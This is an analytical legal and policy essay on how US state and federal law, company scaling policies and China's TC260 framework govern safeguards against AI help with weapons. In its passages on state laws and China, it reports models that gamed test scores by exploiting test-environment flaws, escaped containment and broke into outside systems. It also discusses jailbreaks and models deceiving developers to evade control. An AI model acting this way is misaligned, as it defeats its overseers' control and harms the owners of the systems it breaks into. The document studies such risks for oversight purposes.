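A government agency that buys a model can make a safeguard a term of the contract. If the developer then switches off the safeguard, the agency can end the contract or claim damages. A developer that knowingly bills the government while hiding the breach may also violate the False Claims Act, which provides for three times the government's losses plus penalties. Employees who know about the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Liability under the Act requires that the breach be material to the government's decision to pay, which is easier to show if the contract states plainly that the safeguard matters.

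A contract covers only what the agency is buying, which may not include the public version. The agency may also want fewer restrictions than the public version has, for instance because it does defensive research on pathogens.

### Statements to investors

Federal securities law forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a loss. If the statement is in the registration document for a public offering, they generally don't have to prove that the company knew it was false.

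Our developer would risk liability if it told investors that its filter covered all traffic and the share price fell when the truth came out. Vague assurances that it takes safety seriously usually don't create liability. The law also protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, although the statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. These laws protect investors' money, so a developer that told investors it had no biological safeguards would have complied.

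### The Texas defence and NIST's Generative AI Profile

Texas is the clearest example of a state rewarding companies for following NIST guidance. Section 552.105 of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, offers a defence connected with NIST's Generative AI Profile, but following the Profile is not enough to establish the defence.

The defence applies when a company discovers its own violation of the Act. If the company finds the violation through an internal review, it is not liable as long as it "substantially complies" with the latest version of the Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company that finds the violation through red-teaming or other testing has a defence even if it doesn't follow the NIST Profile. The Profile therefore matters mainly to companies that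 find a violation some other way, such as by auditing their records.

The defence also has little to do with weapons, because the chapter it belongs to doesn't require weapons safeguards. The chapter's bans cover matters such as discrimination, sexual material involving children and government social scoring. The closest one forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm others or commit crimes. A developer whose weak filter let a stranger get help with a nerve agent did not aim at that result, and a separate clause protects companies when somebody else uses their system in a prohibited way. Such a developer would therefore probably not need the defence. The defence also applies only to actions under the Act, so it would not stop the victims of an attack from suing for negligence.

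Only the state's attorney general can enforce the chapter, though licensing agencies may impose extra sanctions on the attorney general's recommendation. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a high-level description of a company's monitoring and user safeguards. The company then gets 60 days to fix any violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalties are small for a leading developer: $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

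The Profile itself does deal with weapons. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), to give the document its main title, lists 12 risks of generative AI, beginning with easier access to CBRN information or capabilities. It includes offensive hacking under information security. Among its suggested actions are these:

- before developing a highly capable model, write a plan for periodically testing whether it could contribute to CBRN or cyber misuse, and for responding to the results;
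- set minimum thresholds that a model must meet before the company approves its release;
- plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk;
- involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks.

A company that followed all this advice would have much of what a weapons-misuse policy needs. But the Profile doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is unacceptable, and NIST notes that not every action is relevant to every company. That makes it hard to tell whether a company "substantially complies". A company could also choose another recognised framework, which might not mention weapons. And because the Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, if NIST weakened the CBRN advice, Texas would automatically accept the weaker text.

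In July 2024, NIST's Profile cited research in which language models gave little more help with planning biological attacks than a search engine did. Later uplift studies have made this account of the danger out of date, but a defendant might still quote it to argue that a filter was unnecessary.

No court ruling or official penalty in the United States appears to have depended on a weapons-misuse safeguard under any of these five routes. Negligence claims require a victim and investors' claims usually require a loss, so a safeguard can fail many times before either kind of claim is possible.

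### What companies promised without a legal duty

The two best-known sets of biological safeguards, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, came from company policies. Each company activated its safeguards before August 2025, when the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk began to apply.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a given capability. It activated the set called ASL-3, mainly for chemical and biological weapons risks, in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). To meet its own standard, the company developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.

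Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, contains the two thresholds that the company applied to Mythos 5.1. The lower one concerns known weapons. For models past it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. That promise is definite enough for an agency to test in a deception case. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. For models past that one, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share policy recommendations with governments.

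OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three categories of severe risk. A model is "High" in this category if it gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this level triggers security controls and, for models released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so it can't lower its estimate of the danger just because a rival's model already offers the same help.

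OpenAI first applied these safeguards in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could give novices such help, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. It treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even while a model is used only inside the company.

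*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, says that OpenAI will extend the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. The company had already paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. These pauses are some evidence that voluntary thresholds affect what a company does, although the Hugging Face hack had given OpenAI another strong reason to slow down. Who does the work under the framework is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

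No statute fixes the content of these policies, and companies can adjust them as their models approach a threshold. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that a widely shared jailbreak was a more likely route to a weapon than theft by an employee. That may be right, but the company did not need outside approval to make the change. In October 2024, Anthropic had disclosed several small departures from its policy, including finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded partly by extending the testing interval to six months.

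### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The previous version described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version removed this language and turned some of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

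Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. "It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism.

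The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Some of the security it might need at higher levels against the most capable state hackers may be impossible for one company to achieve.

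Critics object that the promise was valuable because breaking it would have hurt the company. Williams and Freund argue that, under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

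Anthropic's promise to pause was less firm than it sounded, because a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who on balance came to view the new policy more favourably, prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That is a good argument for changing the policy, but a poor answer to people who had taken the promise at face value and whom Anthropic did not correct.

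Anthropic's reasoning is also less persuasive for biological filters than for security against states. By its own account, it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It could have kept a narrow promise not to release a model past the lower biological threshold without those safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy comes close by promising to maintain them, but it does not explicitly commit Anthropic to pause if they prove inadequate.

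Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any of the safeguards already in use, so the February change is not evidence that its models became easier to misuse for biological weapons. Keeping those safeguards does not show that they are good enough, either. The change matters more for future models. If one crosses the higher biological threshold, it is only a recommendation that the industry make it unlikely for even a well-funded team to reliably jailbreak the model or misuse stolen weights.

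Version 3.4 contains conditional promises to delay development, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up research. So crossing a biological threshold would not by itself trigger them, though Anthropic can still choose to pause at any time.

The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy. Cyber operations had been under assessment but were never a formal category. Anthropic can still have safeguards in those areas, as it does for hacking with Fable 5.1, but the policy now contains fewer commitments that a court or regulator could hold it to. A deception claim over the February change itself would be difficult, because Anthropic announced the new terms openly and the old ones contained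 the escape clause.

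## State laws on frontier AI and proposals for federal ones

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which lets the state enforce a company's voluntary promises about weapons misuse. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties start a year later.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the rewrite brought the law closer to California's, applied it to fewer developers and reduced the penalties.

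### Which developers and which catastrophes

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model can have systemic risk under the AI Act and still be too small for the American laws. The American laws don't cover specialised biology models of any size, because such models aren't designed for general use.

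The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties, which are to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clause in each law covers only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could neglect these duties without risking that penalty.

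The definition of "catastrophic risk" is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute in a database of AI laws, as in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

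- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

CBRN weapons therefore appear in the operative text of these laws, whereas the EU AI Act mentions them only in a recital. The laws don't define "expert-level", and they exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could use this exclusion to defend a model that recites a textbook, but would have more trouble defending one that works out why a particular virus culture keeps dying, since no textbook contains that answer.

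The wording on cyberattacks leaves a larger gap, because it covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. In the largely automated intrusion that came to light in November 2025, humans still made the critical decisions. A developer could argue that this was meaningful human oversight, even though the humans were the criminals. If a court agreed, help with such an attack would not count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it did. The state could respond that the legislature's findings in SB 53 mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in general, but the definition itself supports the developer's reading.

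### A duty to write a policy and follow it

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects. Those that matter most for weapons are:

- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies once it has assessed the model;
- how it reviews those mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company;
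- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights from theft.

California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which should make a vague framework somewhat harder to defend there.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can meet this requirement, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish them. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This gives the states some information about unreleased models, to which the EU's Act applies to a disputed extent.

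All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes a case against a company that quietly switched off its pathogen filter much simpler than it would be under general consumer law. If the filter was in the framework, the state only has to show that the company didn't do what it had written, and doesn't have to show that the filter mattered to any customer.

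None of the laws requires a developer to filter outputs, train a model to refuse requests, vet its users or get approval before releasing a model. In New York and Illinois, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts.

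### Incidents, audits and penalties

The laws differ most in their timing and in how they check compliance.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
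| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must be reported to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

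In most cases, developers have nothing to report under the New York and California laws until someone has been hurt. New York then allows 72 hours and California 15 days. A theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice the theft itself is reportable within five days. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions nobody uses is not an incident under the state laws or in the EU. The only category in the state laws that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

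Even the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 might not qualify. Nobody is known to have been injured, so it would depend on whether OpenAI's models deceived OpenAI or merely found a flaw in their test environment.

The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins (2026). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted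 copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to independent verification. This is partly right, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the section on frameworks. If a company promised to run one weak test for biological risk, the auditor would check that the company had run it, not whether the test was adequate.

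### A framework that promises little about biological weapons

Suppose a large developer's framework covers cyberattacks and loss of control thoroughly but has only two sentences on biology. In those sentences, the developer states that its staff will test before each release whether the model can guide a complete novice through making a pandemic pathogen with no other help, and that management will consider further safeguards if it can.

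The developer couldn't have left biology out altogether. The laws define a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and they list expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way such a risk can arise. A framework that omitted this risk would probably not comply, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for that alone.

The two sentences greatly reduce the developer's legal risk. Suppose its tests show that the new model troubleshoots virology experiments better than most specialists but can't guide a novice from start to finish. The model is then below the threshold, so the developer can publish an honest summary and release the model with no biology filter while still following its own written policy.

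California's attorney general could reply that a promise to "consider" safeguards doesn't mitigate anything, so the developer never had a real framework. This argument is reasonable and might succeed against a framework that was plainly a sham. But I expect the developer to win, because SB 53 has no standard for how low a threshold or how good a safeguard must be. The legislature did write that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put this in the law's findings, not among the duties.

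A competitor with a stricter framework faces more legal risk. If it promised to run a classifier on every answer about pathogens, then turned it off for two weeks to save computing power, it would have violated the law, even though its model was better protected for the rest of the year. A lawyer for either company would have some reason to recommend promising less.

A developer can also weaken its framework later without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Dropping a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would be lawful under all three statutes if the company published the change and gave its reasons.

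### Should developers choose the contents?

California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025) reports that he shared the bill's goals but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of experts, who made recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel to SB 1047 that tries to put those recommendations into law.

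New York's legislation changed in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, prohibited deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 rewrite has no such prohibition. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have directly challenged the developer that wrote two sentences on biology, by arguing that releasing its model was unreasonably dangerous.

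The best argument for the weaker design is that nobody yet knows how to write the stronger one well. A statute that prescribed a particular test or filter could be out of date before a court had interpreted it. A duty to publish and follow a framework lets the methods change. It also stops a company from dropping a safeguard without disclosing it, and lets legislators compare companies' thresholds. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since followed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on published frameworks.

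Critics reply that the state can't tell whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU's AI Office has the power to test models, but SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power, which makes whistleblowers very important. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and require large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

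The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover. The laws don't specify how to count violations, so a long failure might lead to more than one penalty. Even so, a fine is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a leading model a month early, though bad publicity might.

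Audits address the complaint about checking compliance, at least in Illinois, but not the complaint about what companies' commitments contain, which is more serious for weapons misuse. The design holds companies to what they have said, so it works best on those that already take biological risk seriously and least well on those that don't. An attacker can choose which company's model to use.

### Enforcement so far

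Only California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026. Under *California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026), the state can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, but it does not appear to have announced any such penalty.

This is weak evidence that companies are complying. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders wouldn't normally see them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

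### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law, but a president can't do so by executive order alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order left the laws in force.

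The next serious attempt at pre-emption offered federal safety rules in exchange. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have pre-empted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 and its two successors are such laws. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

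Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. Whether this is right depends on what state law would have done in those three years. For weapons safeguards, stronger federal duties might have been worth losing SB 53, but the states would also have lost the ability to pass a stricter law after an alarming test result, which would have been a more serious loss.

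In September, a draft by Senate negotiators proposed a different exchange. It would override state AI laws and, in return, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would come closer than anything in the state statutes to requiring adequate weapons safeguards, since a court could ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

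None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so no federal AI statute overrides the three state laws. However, California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. Illinois allows this for its whole Act, provided the federal document also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to comply with the federal document violates state law, so non-binding federal guidance could become binding on a company in Illinois.

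### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three proposals for federal regulation were before Congress or in circulation at the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would pre-empt stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

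The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its original requirements, which vary with developer size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. At that stage, its sponsors still presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing models.

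Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The developer with two sentences on biology might therefore meet the bill's paperwork requirements, as it would in California. Unlike in California, however, the government could run its own evaluation of the model and block it if the results were bad enough. Supporters put much of their hope in outside checks. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argues that fixed rules will fail and that a competitive market of accountable, independent verifiers would work better.

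Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under such a system, the regulator could refuse a licence until the developer added a biology filter, and the developer would have to justify the release before anyone could misuse the model. Hashim and colleagues suggest that this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, it might change little in practice at first, but a developer that now cooperates voluntarily could no longer refuse.

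The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it in November. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called a similar idea, independent monitors, one of the most promising suggestions. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability fits an agent that hacks a stranger's computers better than a chatbot that answers a poisoner's question, because the poisoner, not the chatbot, attacks the third party. Most of the draft's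 measures would take 18 months to start.

AI companies have also been promoting their own proposals. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

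The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require them. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless it is reintroduced.

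## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its non-binding status

China's most direct official advice on weapons misuse is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which no company has to follow. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026.

### Who writes the framework

TC260 prepared version 3.0 of the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to the release notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Companies, research institutes and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support took part. The framework is therefore a good guide to the regulator's concerns, even though the CAC did not issue it as a rule.

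In China, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations, and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, but a standards committee cannot issue any of these. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, documents that rank below departmental rules cannot create penalties, so the CAC could not fine a developer merely for ignoring the framework. The framework is also not a national standard, since it has no GB or GB/T number.

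TC260 publishes it in both Chinese and English, partly for readers abroad. The introduction to the first version, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents it as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote cooperation among governments, international organisations and companies. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards.)

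### Weapons in the first two versions

Version 1.0 of the framework, dated 9 September 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warned of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. Both warnings closely follow the definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued about ten months earlier. TC260 seems to have borrowed the American description and added missiles.

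TC260 gave brief advice alongside these warnings. Developers should keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training data. Providers should remove functions that people might abuse and improve how they trace what their systems are ultimately used for. TC260 did not recommend a test for dangerous capabilities or specify how much help with a weapon would be too much. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this first version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

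Version 2.0 of the framework, which TC260 published in September 2025, made loss of control over weapons knowledge a separate risk. It explains that training data is broad enough to include the basic theory behind these weapons, and that a model that can also look up documents while it answers might help extremists or terrorists turn that theory into a usable design. Such lookups weaken the framework's advice on training data, because a model can retrieve a paper from the internet even if its developer removed it before training.

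The second version was also more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes TC260's technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. Sheehan and Singer called this version a "standards roadmap" and saw in it a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

### What version 3.0 adds on cyberattacks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a section on hacking. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread weapons that operate by themselves. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may stop working. An agent with a legitimate task may also break the rules and attack other systems without being told to.

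TC260 supports this last warning with recent cases. In one, a model trying to improve its test score exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped and broke into real systems outside. TC260 names no company, but the description fits the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

Some of China's concern is about foreign models. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story. Safeguards on Chinese models would not reduce that risk, so it gives Beijing a stronger reason to improve its defences than to impose new duties on its own developers.

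### Biological weapons and the Foreign Ministry's answer

Xinhua's release notice does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The next day, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to version 3.0, which he said had updated the risk classification and suggested technical and governance measures. He did not describe any safeguard against biological weapons.

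"Suggestions" accurately describes the framework's legal status. But it is a rather weak answer to a question about a mass-casualty weapon, because the ministry could have cited a binding rule if it had a suitable one.

In version 3.0, TC260's principles include studying common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks and acting promptly on risks to national security and human survival. Both are broad enough to cover a biological attack, but neither specifies what an engineer should build.

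In a passage about data leaks, TC260 notes that knowledge from the training data stays hidden in a model's parameters, and that users may extract it through leading questions or deliberate attacks. The same is true of knowledge about pathogens, so a developer that did not filter it out before training would have to rely on refusals and output filters to keep it from users.

### Open models

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, so the advice on open models may matter more in China than anywhere else. TC260 identifies two weaknesses in open models: users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once. If someone discovers a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a company that runs the model on its own computers can block the jailbreak for everybody, perhaps within hours, but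 a company that has published the weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch to it.

TC260 also criticises closed models because the vendor alone designs the safety mechanisms and outsiders find them hard to audit. For weapons misuse, a pathogen filter that outsiders cannot inspect is a problem, but a less serious one than a filter that anybody can remove.

Openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July hack after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, AsiaOne reports. It also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment of the UK AI Security Institute in August, so poor containment is a problem for Chinese as well as American models.

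A presenter on the state broadcaster CCTV described version 3.0 as drawing red lines around the downloading and use of open-source models, with explicit prohibitions. Read literally, this description covers people who use a model, not developers who decide to publish one. Because the framework has no legal force, its prohibitions are only strong advice, and someone who disables a downloaded model's refusals breaks Chinese law only if another rule forbids it.

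### How the framework grades risk and divides the work

TC260 proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, the setting where people use it and how widely they use it. Developers and others would then match their precautions to the grade. The framework has no compute threshold like those in the AI Act and the American state laws, so a small but capable model could in principle get a high grade.

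The scheme works well for a medical chatbot or a driverless bus, where more users usually mean more potential victims. It fits weapons misuse less well, because one attacker with one copy of a model may be enough to harm many people. Developers also can't easily assess the setting in advance when students, chemists and poisoners all use the same general-purpose model. A developer concerned about biological attacks should give most weight to the model's capabilities, even if the model has few users.

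TC260 addresses separate guidelines to model developers, application developers, operators and users. A company that trains a model and offers it as a chatbot would need to consult most of these. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a CCTV story on China National Radio's website, 央广网, companies should build security into every step from design to withdrawal, while government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation.

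In that story, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies also described checking the companies' work through a combination of self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing of safety guardrails still urgently needed to be put in place, along with tests for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

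Wang's remark is the more revealing of the two. Without such testing, a company's filter for questions about pathogens could be weak and the regulator might not find out, even if the planned system of checks is sensible.

### The yardstick argument

In a CCTV interview about two days after the framework's release, the presenter asked Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, how companies could be brought to act on a document that was not mandatory. In the transcript republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen answers that the framework is still a yardstick regulators can use when they supervise companies, and that companies which follow it will earn more trust from users. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) has a shorter English version, in which regulators "may follow this guideline".

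Regulators could plausibly use the framework against a company, but only to help interpret a binding rule. One such rule may be the ban on content that endangers national security in the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services. If a public chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could argue that the answer broke this rule. It could then cite the framework to show that the company had been warned about weapons data and had a recognised way to reduce the danger. That would make it hard for the company to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

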